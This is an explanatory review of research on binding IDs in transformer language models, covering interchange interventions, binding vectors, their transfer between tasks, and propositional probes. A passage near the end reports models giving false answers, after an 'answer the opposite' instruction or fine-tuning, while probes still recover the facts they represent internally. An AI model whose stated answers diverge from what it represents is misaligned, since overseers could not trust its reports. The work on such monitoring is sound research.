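# Binding IDs in language models and their reuse across reasoning tasks

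## Binding, and what it means for tasks to share a mechanism

In research on language models, *binding* means representing which attribute in a text belongs to which entity, such as which person lives in which country or which object is in which box. *Slot Machines* (2026) points out that a model probably could not hold a basic conversation without some form of binding. Since 2023, experiments on model internals have suggested that models bind with abstract codes, known as binding IDs or ordering IDs, and that later computation uses these codes to find the right piece of earlier text. It is harder to determine whether models use one such mechanism for many kinds of reasoning, partly because researchers mean different things by "the same mechanism".

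Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, start from a passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If a model is asked which city Bob lives in, the correct answer is Bangkok. Exchanging the two names keeps exactly the same words in the passage but changes the answer to Paris. A model that had only a list of those words could rule out Tokyo and Cairo, but it would have to guess between Paris and Bangkok. To answer correctly, it also needs to know which person is paired with which country. The number of possible pairings grows fast, from 2 for two people and two countries to more than 3.6 million for ten people and ten countries.

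The question about Bob depends on two kinds of fact. The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and that fact is stored in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training. The fact that Bob lives there comes only from this passage. Since the weights don't change while the model reads, the pairing of Bob with Thailand must be in its activations, the temporary values it computes for each text. Feng and Steinhardt distinguish the binding problem, which concerns activations, from the recall of trained facts, which has its own research literature.

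Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about a version of this problem long before language models existed. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, considered a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. In such a network, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing marks whether Mary is loved or hated. They allowed that a network could distinguish the two by implementing a classical symbol system, but doubted that there was any other way. In response, Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed multiplying every element of a vector for the role by every element of a vector for its filler, then adding up the results for all the pairs. This showed that networks can bind in principle, but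 left open what a trained network does.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers at each token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. It begins as little more than the identity of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds to it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, write the step from layer $\ell$ to the next, at token $t$, as

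$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The MLP term comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. Only the attention term moves information between positions, so the model can link "Bob" in the question to "Thailand" in the passage only through attention.

Attention consists of many *attention heads* working side by side. A head computes a query vector from the token that is doing the reading, $\mathbf{q}_t = W_Q\mathbf{r}_t$, and two vectors from every token it may read from: a key, $\mathbf{k}_s = W_K\mathbf{r}_s$, and a value, $\mathbf{v}_s = W_V\mathbf{r}_s$. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that token gets:

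$$\alpha_{t\to s} = \frac{e^{\,\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_s/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{u} e^{\,\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_u/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector and the sum runs over every token $u$ that the head may read from. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result, after one more matrix, into the residual stream of the reading token. Matching and copying use different matrices, and a good deal follows from that. A head at the end of the question can find the right place by matching one piece of information, say a code for "second person mentioned", and bring back a different one, say the word "Thailand". Prakash and colleagues call retrieval of this kind a lookback.

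The last term is *subspace*, which is the space spanned by a set of directions. A vector of several thousand numbers can hold many kinds of information at once, and a model can keep each kind in its own small subspace. The directions seldom line up with individual entries of the vector, so researchers have to search for them. Once they have a candidate subspace, they can replace the part of the vector that lies in it and leave the rest unchanged. If $W$ is the matrix that projects onto the subspace, and $\mathbf{h}_o$ and $\mathbf{h}_c$ are vectors from two runs of the model, then replacing that part of $\mathbf{h}_o$ with the same part of $\mathbf{h}_c$ gives $W\mathbf{h}_c + (I-W)\mathbf{h}_o$.

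### Interchange interventions

That edit is the core of the main experimental method in this field, the *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts, move one activation from the second run into the first, and see how the answer is affected. The Alice and Bob example below follows a design that Prakash and colleagues used with stories about drinks.

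The original prompt is the one above, with Alice in France first and Bob in Thailand second. The counterfactual prompt puts Bob first and changes the countries, so that Bob lives in the capital city of Egypt and Alice lives in the capital city of Italy. The question in both prompts is where Bob lives. Without intervention, the model answers Bangkok to the original and Cairo to the counterfactual.

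1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the residual stream vector at the last token of the prompt, at some chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, stop at the same token and layer, and overwrite the vector there with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual on the edited vector.
4. Read off the answer and compare it with what each hypothesis predicts.

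If the saved vector already held the answer, the model should now output Cairo. If it held nothing relevant to the question, the model should still output Bangkok. If it held only a reference, such as "the person mentioned first", the later layers would follow that reference in the original passage, where the first person is Alice, and the model would output Paris. Paris is the wrong answer to both prompts, and an edit that merely damaged the computation would be unlikely to produce it consistently. A consistent shift to Paris would therefore be strong evidence that the vector holds a reference.

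To score such an experiment, researchers write the hypothesis as a small program, or causal model, with explicit variables such as "order of the queried person". They apply the matching swap to the program's variable and to the model's activation, and count agreements. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, over $N$ pairs of an original prompt $o_i$ and a counterfactual $c_i$ is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{model}^{\mathrm{patched}}(o_i,c_i)=\mathrm{program}^{\mathrm{patched}}(o_i,c_i)\right]$$

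With 80 pairs and 76 agreements, the IIA is 0.95. Each score applies to one hypothesis at one place, so the same patch can score near 1 for "this vector holds a reference" and near 0 for "this vector holds the answer". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal theory of these swaps, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the score to subspaces.

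To get a perfect IIA, a network must produce the right outputs and compute them the way the proposed program does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network that gives the right output on all four of its possible inputs but has an IIA of only 81.25%, because its output differs from the program's in six of the 32 possible swaps.

A high IIA can also mislead when the researcher has too much freedom in choosing which part of the activations to match with which variable. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, cite a warning by Sutter and colleagues that any network can be made to fit any algorithm if this matching is unrestricted. Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only linear subspaces, comparing the result with random subspaces of the same size, and testing the subspace on a task not used to find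 it, which also tests whether the tasks share a mechanism.

Intervening on activations is more work than training a simple classifier (a probe) to read the binding off them, but a probe shows only that the information is there. Activations contain many by-products that later computation doesn't use. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports an example in GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model. Certain heads that signal to later heads which words to ignore on one task were also active on a second, where they attended to the colour words among which the model had to choose. When the researchers overwrote these heads' output with activations from another prompt, the model's margin for the right answer rose slightly, by around 1 to 3%. The heads were, if anything, interfering with the answer, though their activity alone could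 have suggested that they contributed to it.

All of this requires access to a model's internals, so nearly everything known about binding comes from open-weight models, many of them small or several years old. The non-frontier models studied in *Slot Machines* struggle with a binding task that newer frontier models can do, which suggests that the newer models may have developed a more sophisticated way of binding.

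### Three kinds of task

The question of sharing comes up for three families of task.

*Entity tracking* means answering questions about where things are or what they contain after a text has described them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that, for example, place a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the". The model should continue with "medicine". Each box is a key with one attribute, its contents. Harder versions have longer lists or move things around before the question.

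*False-belief stories* ask what a character believes when that may differ from the facts. In the Sally-Anne test, a classic psychology test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and then Anne moves it to a box. The right answer is that Sally will expect the marble to be in the basket. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, use stories of this form, such as one about a food truck that drives to another street once Alice is out of sight. Prakash and colleagues use simpler stories, in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". Each container is filled only once, so a character can lack a belief about its contents but cannot hold an outdated one. In both kinds of story, the key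 the model uses for lookup must include both the character and the object.

*Multi-hop reasoning* chains two or more facts, using the result of one as the query for the next. "The key is in the red box. The red box is in the kitchen. Which room is the key in?" takes two lookups, and the question does not mention the red box that links them. The question about Bob is also multi-hop in a way, but the first step, from Bob to Thailand, uses the passage, while the second, from Thailand to Bangkok, uses the model's weights. This difference limits how much of multi-hop reasoning binding can explain, because a code that pairs words in a passage can only help with the steps that the passage supplies.

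At this level of description, the three task families are alike, since each requires the model to go from a key to whatever the text attached to it. But the model could still have learned a separate mechanism for each family.

### Three senses of sharing

The weakest claim is that two tasks use the *same procedure*, meaning that the language model goes through the same steps in both. To establish this, a researcher writes one causal model, fits its variables to the activations separately for each task, and checks that the IIA is high for both. This experiment doesn't compare the parts of the language model that carry out the steps.

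Suppose a model answers questions about boxes with heads in layers 10 to 20, and questions about people with heads in layers 30 to 40. In both cases the heads label each entity and its attribute with an order code, carry the queried entity's code to the end of the question, match it against the labels and copy back the attribute. One causal model fits both tasks perfectly. Yet if the heads in layers 10 to 20 were switched off, the model would fail the box questions and still answer the questions about people as before. In programming terms, the model has two copies of the same function, and a repair to one would not be expected to fix the other.

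Different models can also carry out the same steps with different parts. The circuit (the set of components that together produce a behaviour) that Merullo and colleagues examined in GPT-2 Medium was first found in GPT-2 Small. They reproduced its steps in the larger model, which has different heads. Models can also resemble each other less closely than this. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared several models of about a billion parameters on the same task and found that both the specific heads and the type of attention pattern that carried the causal signal differed between them.

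The second claim is that two tasks use the *same components*. Researchers test this by patching or switching off one component at a time to find which heads matter for each task, then comparing the lists. Merullo and colleagues did this for two tasks. The first was to complete "Robert gave a ring to" with the name of the other person in the sentence. The second was to report the colour of one of three objects, which is itself a small binding problem. Of the 32 heads they counted as most important, 25 (78%) were common to both tasks, including many of the heads that copy the answer at the end. The heads that steered this copying marked the name to ignore in the first task, but pointed to the object in question in the second.

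How impressive 78% is depends on how much two unrelated tasks would overlap, which can be a lot. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. They measured overlap as the share of components that appear in both circuits out of all that appear in either. With their main method, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that two methods extracted for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Knocking out a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's. Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks that seem to matter for everything, whereas Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads. Their case is also supported by the circuit for the "greater than" task, in which a model has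 to complete a span of years with a later year. That circuit has essentially no overlap with the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small. But in a case study of Llama-3.2-3B, the few heads that Li and Subramani found in the shared part had general-purpose roles. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly reports that the core common to circuits extracted from different inputs was rich in heads of the standard copying mechanism. Two tasks may therefore share heads because both end by copying a word. To show that they share a *binding* mechanism, an experimenter has to find heads whose removal harms performance on both tasks but not on tasks that involve no binding.

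The third claim is that two tasks use the *same code*, so that a vector taken from one works in the other. An interchange intervention across tasks tests this. The experimenter takes the activation that marks something as second in a list of boxes, puts it in the corresponding place in a story about people, and checks whether the model now treats that person as the second. Feng and Steinhardt ran such a test by moving binding vectors, the directions that carry binding IDs, from one task to another. Steele and colleagues ran one for a different code, which marks whether a statement holds in reality or only in a belief, a painting or a hypothetical. A subspace they had trained to control one such context also controlled the others, far better than random subspaces did.

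This transplant test is the strictest of the three standards, but passing it does not quite imply meeting the other two. If a vector from the box task works in the story task, then whatever reads the code in the story can also read the code from the boxes, but the heads that *wrote* the code may still differ. Two tasks can also use the same head but keep their codes in different directions within it, so a transplanted vector would have no effect. A full case that two tasks share a mechanism therefore requires both the transplant and the comparison of heads.

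### What a domain-general subroutine would require

In programming, a subroutine is a piece of code that many parts of a program call to do the same job. The claim that binding is a domain-general subroutine in a language model has three parts.

The code has to be independent of content, so whatever marks "Bob" and "Thailand" as belonging together must also do so for "box B" and "banana". *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common finding for ordering codes, where a model asked about the second box uses a representation of "second" to find the second fruit, whatever that fruit is.

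The claim that reasoning tasks share a binding mechanism requires evidence that different kinds of task use it. If a vector transfers from capitals to fruits, the vocabulary has changed, but both tasks still list entities with their attributes and then ask about one of them. The vector would also have to transfer between families of tasks, for example from tracking the contents of boxes to tracking beliefs, or from a single lookup to a chain of lookups.

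Tasks that share a mechanism must also have parts that can be exchanged without loss. The degree of loss can be measured by comparing a vector taken from another task with the task's own vector in the same position. Sahin and colleagues did this for a signal that marks whether a belief, a photograph or a variable in a computer program is out of date. When they steered belief stories, directions taken from photographs had 111% of the effect of the stories' own directions, and directions taken from program code had 75%. Other transfers were weaker. Directions from code had 23% of the native effect on photograph prompts, and directions from belief stories had 36% on code prompts. Zero on this scale is the effect of random directions of the same size, so even 23% is a real effect, but it is too small for the two sets of directions to count as interchangeable.

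## Binding ID vectors and their transfer between tasks

Much of the research on binding in language models starts from a mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023. They studied it mainly in LLaMA-30b, an open-weight model from Meta, on a task they call CAPITALS, which uses passages like the one about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand.

1. The model assigns the $k$-th pair of entity and attribute an abstract code, the binding ID, which does not depend on the words involved. Counting from zero, Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1.
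2. The model writes the ID into its activations in two places. The activation at "Bob" encodes both the name and ID 1, and the activation at "Thailand" encodes both the country and ID 1.
3. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds Bob's ID and retrieves the attribute that carries the same one.

On this account, only matching codes link "Bob" and "Thailand", and nothing at the "Thailand" token itself identifies Bob. Two copies of a cloakroom number link a coat to its owner in much the same way.

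Feng and Steinhardt write $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ for the activation of an entity $e$ with ID $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ for the activation of an attribute $a$. They claim that only the word and the ID in these activations affect the answer. Any activation that encodes "Thailand" and ID 1 should therefore work as well as the original, whichever passage it comes from.

### Replacing and moving activations

An interchange intervention can test this claim. Suppose a second passage puts Carol in Peru and Dan in Japan. The activation at "Peru" should encode Peru and ID 0, because Carol and Peru are the first pair. If this activation replaces the one at "France" in the original passage, the model should answer Lima when asked about Alice, and its answer about Bob should stay the same. Feng and Steinhardt call this property *factorizability*. If the activation at "Peru" instead recorded that Carol lives there,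 the model would have no basis for linking Peru to Alice.

They made these replacements at all layers at once and kept the activations at the other tokens of the passage fixed, to test how the model stores the pairs rather than how it forms them. The answers changed as predicted. When they replaced both the first person and the first country, the model gave the right answer for the new person. When asked about the old person, who was no longer in the activations, it spread its probability roughly evenly.

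The entity's binding information was at two tokens, the name and the one after it, so Feng and Steinhardt always edited both. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar spread in the question. Accuracy fell from 98% to 37% when the researchers stopped the last token of a prompt from attending to the queried word, and to 6% when they also blocked attention to the token after that word.

A model could also match entities to attributes by where they stand, for example by linking each name to the nearest country. The architecture of LLaMA models makes this easy to check. These models use rotary position embeddings, which apply position information inside each attention computation instead of storing it in the residual stream. The match between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ depends on

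$$(R_m W_Q\mathbf{r}_m)^\top (R_n W_K\mathbf{r}_n)$$

where $R_n$ rotates a vector by an amount that depends on the position. By replacing $R_n$ with the rotation for another position, an experimenter can make the attention heads treat an activation as though it stood elsewhere, without changing the activation itself.

Feng and Steinhardt used this edit to move the two people gradually until they had traded places, then did the same with the two countries. If position alone determined the pairs, the answers would have switched. The model's probabilities hardly changed when the people moved. They shifted slightly when the countries moved, because whichever country came later in the passage became more probable, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards later words and correct for it by subtracting each answer's median log probability before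 checking which answer scores highest. Their accuracy figures below all include this correction.

Despite this second property, *position independence*, the IDs could still encode order of mention, because the model had already written them before the researchers moved the activations. Later work indicates that they do encode it.

### Binding as vector addition

A model could combine a word and an ID in many ways. Feng and Steinhardt proposed the simplest, which is addition:

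$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ gives a vector for the word and $b(k)$ is the binding vector for ID $k$. An entity and its attribute share an ID, but $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ need not be the same vector. Smolensky's scheme needed multiplication because it packed all the pairs into a single representation, where sums would have lost track of which items were paired. A transformer has a separate residual stream for every token, so adding the word and binding vectors at each token can be enough.

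Nobody can read $b_A(k)$ directly off an activation, because the vector for the word is always there too. The difference between two binding vectors is easier to obtain, since the word cancels out:

$$\Delta_A(k)=b_A(k)-b_A(0)=\Gamma_A(a,k)-\Gamma_A(a,0)$$

Feng and Steinhardt estimated $\Delta_A(1)$ by averaging over 500 samples. In each, they subtracted the activation at the first country in one random passage from the activation at the second country in another. Averaging removed whatever was specific to particular countries. They estimated $\Delta_E(1)$ for people in the same way.

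These vectors make it possible to change an ID and leave the word alone. In the Alice and Bob passage, adding $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activation at "France" should give

$$f_A(\text{France})+b_A(0)+\Delta_A(1)=f_A(\text{France})+b_A(1)$$

so that France now carries Bob's ID. Subtracting the same vector at "Thailand" gives Thailand the ID that Alice has. Asked where Bob lives, the model should look for the country with ID 1, find France and answer Paris. Exchanging the IDs of Alice and Bob as well should undo the effect: Bob now has ID 0, so does Thailand, and the answer should return to Bangkok. Edits of this kind are *mean interventions*.

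The results matched the predictions closely. Accuracy here means agreement with the passage as written.

| Question about | No edit | Countries' IDs swapped | People's IDs swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Guessing between the two cities would score about 0.5, so scores near zero mean the model consistently gave the other person's city. The last column is even harder to explain as damage, because accuracy recovers despite twice as much editing. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, with accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00 whichever side received them.

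Binding IDs also form a continuous space. Using the smaller LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the IDs of two pairs and then gave each pair a new ID, a sum of multiples of $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$. Accuracy was around 50% when the new IDs were close together and consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations with negative coefficients that correspond to no pair in any passage. So the model can tell pairs apart using sufficiently different points in this *binding subspace* and does not depend on a fixed list of codes. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the vectors, since an attention score measures how well two vectors match.

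They also ran mean interventions on statements that tie three terms together, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." Each question gives two of the terms, and the model must supply the third. The researchers tried all six ways of assigning the name, country and hobby to the roles of fixed, queried and answered term. In every case, accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, fell to between 0.00 and 0.03 after a swap on one side, and returned to at least 0.99 after a swap on both. These scores are slightly better than those for CAPITALS, probably because the model only has to copy a word rather than recall a capital. But the fixed term was the same in every statement of a passage. Both people in the example are from Italy, so the name alone identifies the hobby. The experiment therefore extends the evidence for binding IDs to new pairs of categories, but it does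 not show how a model uses two terms together to look up a third when both vary.

### Vectors from other tasks

If every task had its own binding vectors, a vector from one task should be no better than a random vector in another. To find out, Feng and Steinhardt took CAPITALS passages with three pairs and subtracted the task's own difference vectors. All three people then carried the same ID, as did all three countries, and accuracy fell to about the one in three expected from guessing. Next, they added difference vectors from a source task. In full, the edit to the activation $\mathbf{z}_{E_k}$ of the $k$-th person was

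$$\mathbf{z}_{E_k}\;\to\;\mathbf{z}_{E_k}-\Delta_E^{\text{CAPITALS}}(k)+\Delta_E^{\text{source}}(k)$$

and they edited the countries in the same way. The last column of the table rescales the accuracies so that adding nothing counts as 0% and adding back the task's own vectors counts as 100%.

| Source of the vectors | Example of a statement | Accuracy in CAPITALS | Share of own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
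| CAPITALS | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 0.88 | 100% |
| PARALLEL | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 0.87 | 98% |
| FRUITS | Alice likes eating the apple | 0.80 | 86% |
| SHAPES | The square is green | 0.71 | 71% |
| BIOS | About Alice: (a short biography) | 0.47 | 29% |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 | 2% |
| Zero vectors | | 0.30 | 0% |

PARALLEL has the same people and countries as CAPITALS but names all the people before any of the countries. Its near-perfect score means that the vectors do not depend on an entity and its attribute sharing a clause. FRUITS keeps the names and changes the attributes. SHAPES is the most demanding comparison because it shares no entities or attributes with CAPITALS, its entities are colours, and each attribute comes before its entity. Its vectors still restored most of the lost accuracy. FRUITS scored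 higher than SHAPES, but the gap may not mean much, because SHAPES had the higher average log probability for the correct answer (−1.18, compared with −1.21 for FRUITS).

The low score for BIOS is probably due more to poorly estimated vectors than to a different code. Each attribute in this task is a biography, typically a sentence long, from which the model has to infer the person's occupation. The interventions change only the first token of an attribute, but the information in a biography is spread over many tokens. Within BIOS, replacing the activation at a name changed the answers as predicted, but replacing the activation at the start of a biography did not. BIOS may therefore supply good vectors for people but bad ones for attributes, and a lookup needs good vectors for both.

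The transfer test is lenient because it replaces the vectors for both the people and the countries with vectors from the same source. Since any well-separated points in the binding subspace can serve as IDs, the source vectors only have to fall within that subspace and match each other. The vector for "second" in SHAPES can differ from the one in CAPITALS. A stricter test would replace only the people's vectors with ones from SHAPES and check whether the model still pairs people and countries correctly. Without such a test, there is stronger evidence that the tasks share a subspace than that they use the same vectors within it.

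All five tasks also have nearly the same prompt. It contains an instruction to answer briefly from the context, a few pairs after the word "Context", a question about one of them after "Question", and the beginning of the answer. A model might form binding vectors of this kind only when the prompt resembles such an exercise. The transfer results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary prose, which may not be followed by a question, and they do not cover lists of more than three pairs, facts that change partway through, or characters' beliefs. Feng and Steinhardt report transfer in only one direction, into CAPITALS.

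They also tested how widely mean interventions work *within* a task. In LLaMA-30b, the edits had the predicted effect on most of the five tasks. On CAPITALS, they compared models from the LLaMA family and from Pythia, a series of open models in many sizes, and found that the edits worked better as models got larger. Every sufficiently large model in both families used binding IDs, and in LLaMA-65b the edits also worked on a version of the task with an extra reasoning step. The larger models had the cleaner structure here, though one might expect them to be harder to interpret. Given this trend, failing to find binding IDs in a small model is poor evidence that a large one lacks them.

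### A multiple-choice task that works differently

Feng and Steinhardt found one task to which this mechanism does not apply. The model classifies a film review as positive or negative and answers with a letter. The prompt lists the options and their letters before the review, so the model must store which letter goes with which option before it reads the review. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this order, so the researchers used tulu-13b, a LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions, which could do it.

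The experiment used two prompts. The original lists "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", and the counterfactual lists "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". For a negative review, the answer is C in the original and A in the counterfactual. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from the end of each line in the counterfactual run into the original run, varying how far back from the end they started. Copying whole lines made the model give the counterfactual answer almost every time, as expected, and copying nothing had no effect. Surprisingly, copying only the last piece of the option word ("ative" in "Negative") and the white space after it was enough to change nearly all the answers.

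If the model used binding IDs here, copying the activations at these tokens should not change its answer. "Negative" is the first option in both prompts, so its last tokens should encode the same word and the same ID in both. Since the prompts differ only in the letters, and the copied activations changed which letter the model chose, those activations must have contained information about the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*, in which the model stores the label at the option and the activations at the label's token no longer affect the answer.

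This exception comes from a single task with two options, in a model that the other experiments did not use, so it is hard to tell whether the task or the model's training is responsible. The same research group later found a binding subspace in a newer Tulu model, so training to follow instructions does not in general remove binding IDs. The exception does show that a model can store a list of lettered options differently from a list of people and countries, even though the lists have the same form, so we can't infer a shared mechanism from that similarity alone.

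### Reading facts from the binding subspace

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to use binding vectors to read a model's representation of a text. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", they wanted to extract from the activations that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist. A few averaged difference vectors aren't enough for this, because the method has to determine whether any two tokens in a passage belong together, so they searched for the whole binding subspace. They worked mainly with Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 whose activations have 5,120 dimensions.

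Their method starts from a passage with two people and two countries and erases the binding information by moving both people's binding vectors to their midpoint, and likewise the countries'. It then adds a small vector $x$ to the first person's activation and subtracts it from the second's, and does the same to the countries with a vector $y$. Let $F(x,y)$ be the probability that the model now gives the right country, averaged over both people and 20 passages. Changing only the people cannot help, because the countries remain indistinguishable, and the reverse is also true. Performance recovers only if $x$ and $y$ match in the way the model expects. For small edits this means

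$$F(x,y)\approx F(0,0)+x^\top H y,\qquad H=\nabla_x\nabla_y F$$

The matrix $H$ of second derivatives (part of a Hessian) thus records which directions at an entity match which directions at an attribute. Its singular value decomposition, $H=USV^\top$, sorts these matches by strength. The strongest directions in $U$ and $V$ span the estimated binding subspaces for entities and attributes, respectively.

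Feng and colleagues tested the subspace with interchange interventions on passages about three people. Swapping only the part of two activations that lay in the top 50 dimensions exchanged their partners. This also worked for swaps involving the third person, although the Hessian method had used only two-person passages to find the subspace. Random subspaces of any size failed because they could not exchange the IDs without also exchanging the words. A subspace learned by gradient descent, a standard method, on two-person passages could exchange the first and second person but not the second and third. The Hessian method had apparently found something closer to the general space of IDs, while the learned subspace had captured only the contrast between two of them.

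From this subspace they built a measure of how strongly two tokens $s$ and $t$ belong together:

$$d(\mathbf{z}_s,\mathbf{z}_t)=\mathbf{z}_s^\top U_{(k)}S_{(k)}^2U_{(k)}^\top \mathbf{z}_t$$

where $U_{(k)}$ and $S_{(k)}$ keep only the $k=50$ strongest directions and the activations come from layer 15. The *propositional probes* combine this measure with simple classifiers that detect names, countries, foods and occupations. For each attribute that the classifiers find, the probe selects the name with the highest $d$ and outputs the pair as a fact.

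The researchers developed the probes on rigid templates. To test them on other kinds of text, they had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the templates as short stories and then translate the stories into Spanish. Each text contains six facts about two people. The table gives the share of texts for which the output contained exactly those six facts, and the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct facts divided by the number of distinct facts in the output and the truth combined. It compares the probes with simply asking the model about each fact.

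| Text | Probes: all six right | Probes: Jaccard | Asking: all six right | Asking: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

A probe that found every word but paired them at random would get about three of the six facts right. Its output would share three facts with the truth out of nine distinct facts in total, a Jaccard index of 0.33. Probes with a random subspace scored between 0.29 and 0.33, so 0.90 on stories and 0.78 in Spanish are far better than chance pairing. Many of the remaining errors in Spanish come from failing to recognise words. The food classifier found the right set of foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts. If the four classifiers' errors were independent, all four would succeed on about 35% of the texts, not far above the 26% that the full probes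 achieved.

These results partly address the limitation of the shared prompt format, since the probes work on running prose in two languages with no question after the passage. But the researchers read the binding information in the stories without editing it, so this is weaker evidence that the model uses it there. The stories are also still about people and their attributes.

In passages about three people, the measure of belonging did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swaps in the same subspace worked. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the 50 dimensions are unrelated to binding. Long descriptions between a name and its country did not hurt performance, but changing the order did. When a passage introduced Alice and Bob as friends and then said where "the latter" lived before "the former", the probes got both countries right only 44% of the time.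 Pairing by order of mention would have scored 0%, and independent guesses would have scored 25%. The subspace therefore seems to carry a mixture of order and the pairing that the text describes. Forcing the probes to give each person a different country raised the score to 76%.

A model's output can also differ from what it represents internally. When the researchers put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template passages, asking the model recovered all six facts in only 7% of cases, while the probes still did so in 98%. They also fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Asking it then failed every time, but the probes still had a Jaccard index of 0.68. Evidently, the model still bound the words largely as the text described, and the errors arose in some later step. A wrong answer therefore doesn't by itself show that binding has failed,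 which complicates any argument that tasks share a mechanism because they fail together.

### Evidence from newer models

Binding IDs also appear in model families newer than LLaMA-30b and the Tulu models. Several studies from 2026 have tested related ideas on newer models, and *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It adapts the binding intervention to Gemma2-9B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B, using prompts that list objects in boxes and then describe a swap of two boxes' contents. The intervention changes the binding ID inside the subspaces that a particular group of attention heads uses, rather than editing whole activations. This redirected the heads' attention to the object with the new ID and shifted the model's answer towards that object. The binding information showed up clearly in both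 the queries and the keys of these heads in the Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in the Llama models.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied the case that the three-term experiment left open, where a lookup needs two keys that both vary. In their texts, each person has several attributes under different relations, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. Working with Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found that an attribute's activation encodes two numbers, one identifying its entity and the other its relation. Both could be read from a handful of directions. Plotted along the two main directions, the attributes form a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation. When they moved an attribute's activation around this plane, the model favoured that attribute most when the activation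 was in its proper cell, and less the further away it was. Disturbing the activations within the plane lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

Dai and colleagues found less consistent transfer than Feng and Steinhardt did. A projection fitted to one domain, such as cities, recovered the two numbers in other domains with varying success. They conclude that the domains do not share a single binding subspace, but that their subspaces have the same structure in different places, so a shift can align them. Adding an estimated shift did improve the fit. However, according to their formula, they calculate a separate shift for each cell of the grid, which requires knowing an attribute's cell in advance, so some of the improvement comes from that information. The two sets of results are compatible because Feng and Steinhardt transferred *differences*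 between binding vectors of the same task, and any constant offset between tasks cancels out of a difference.

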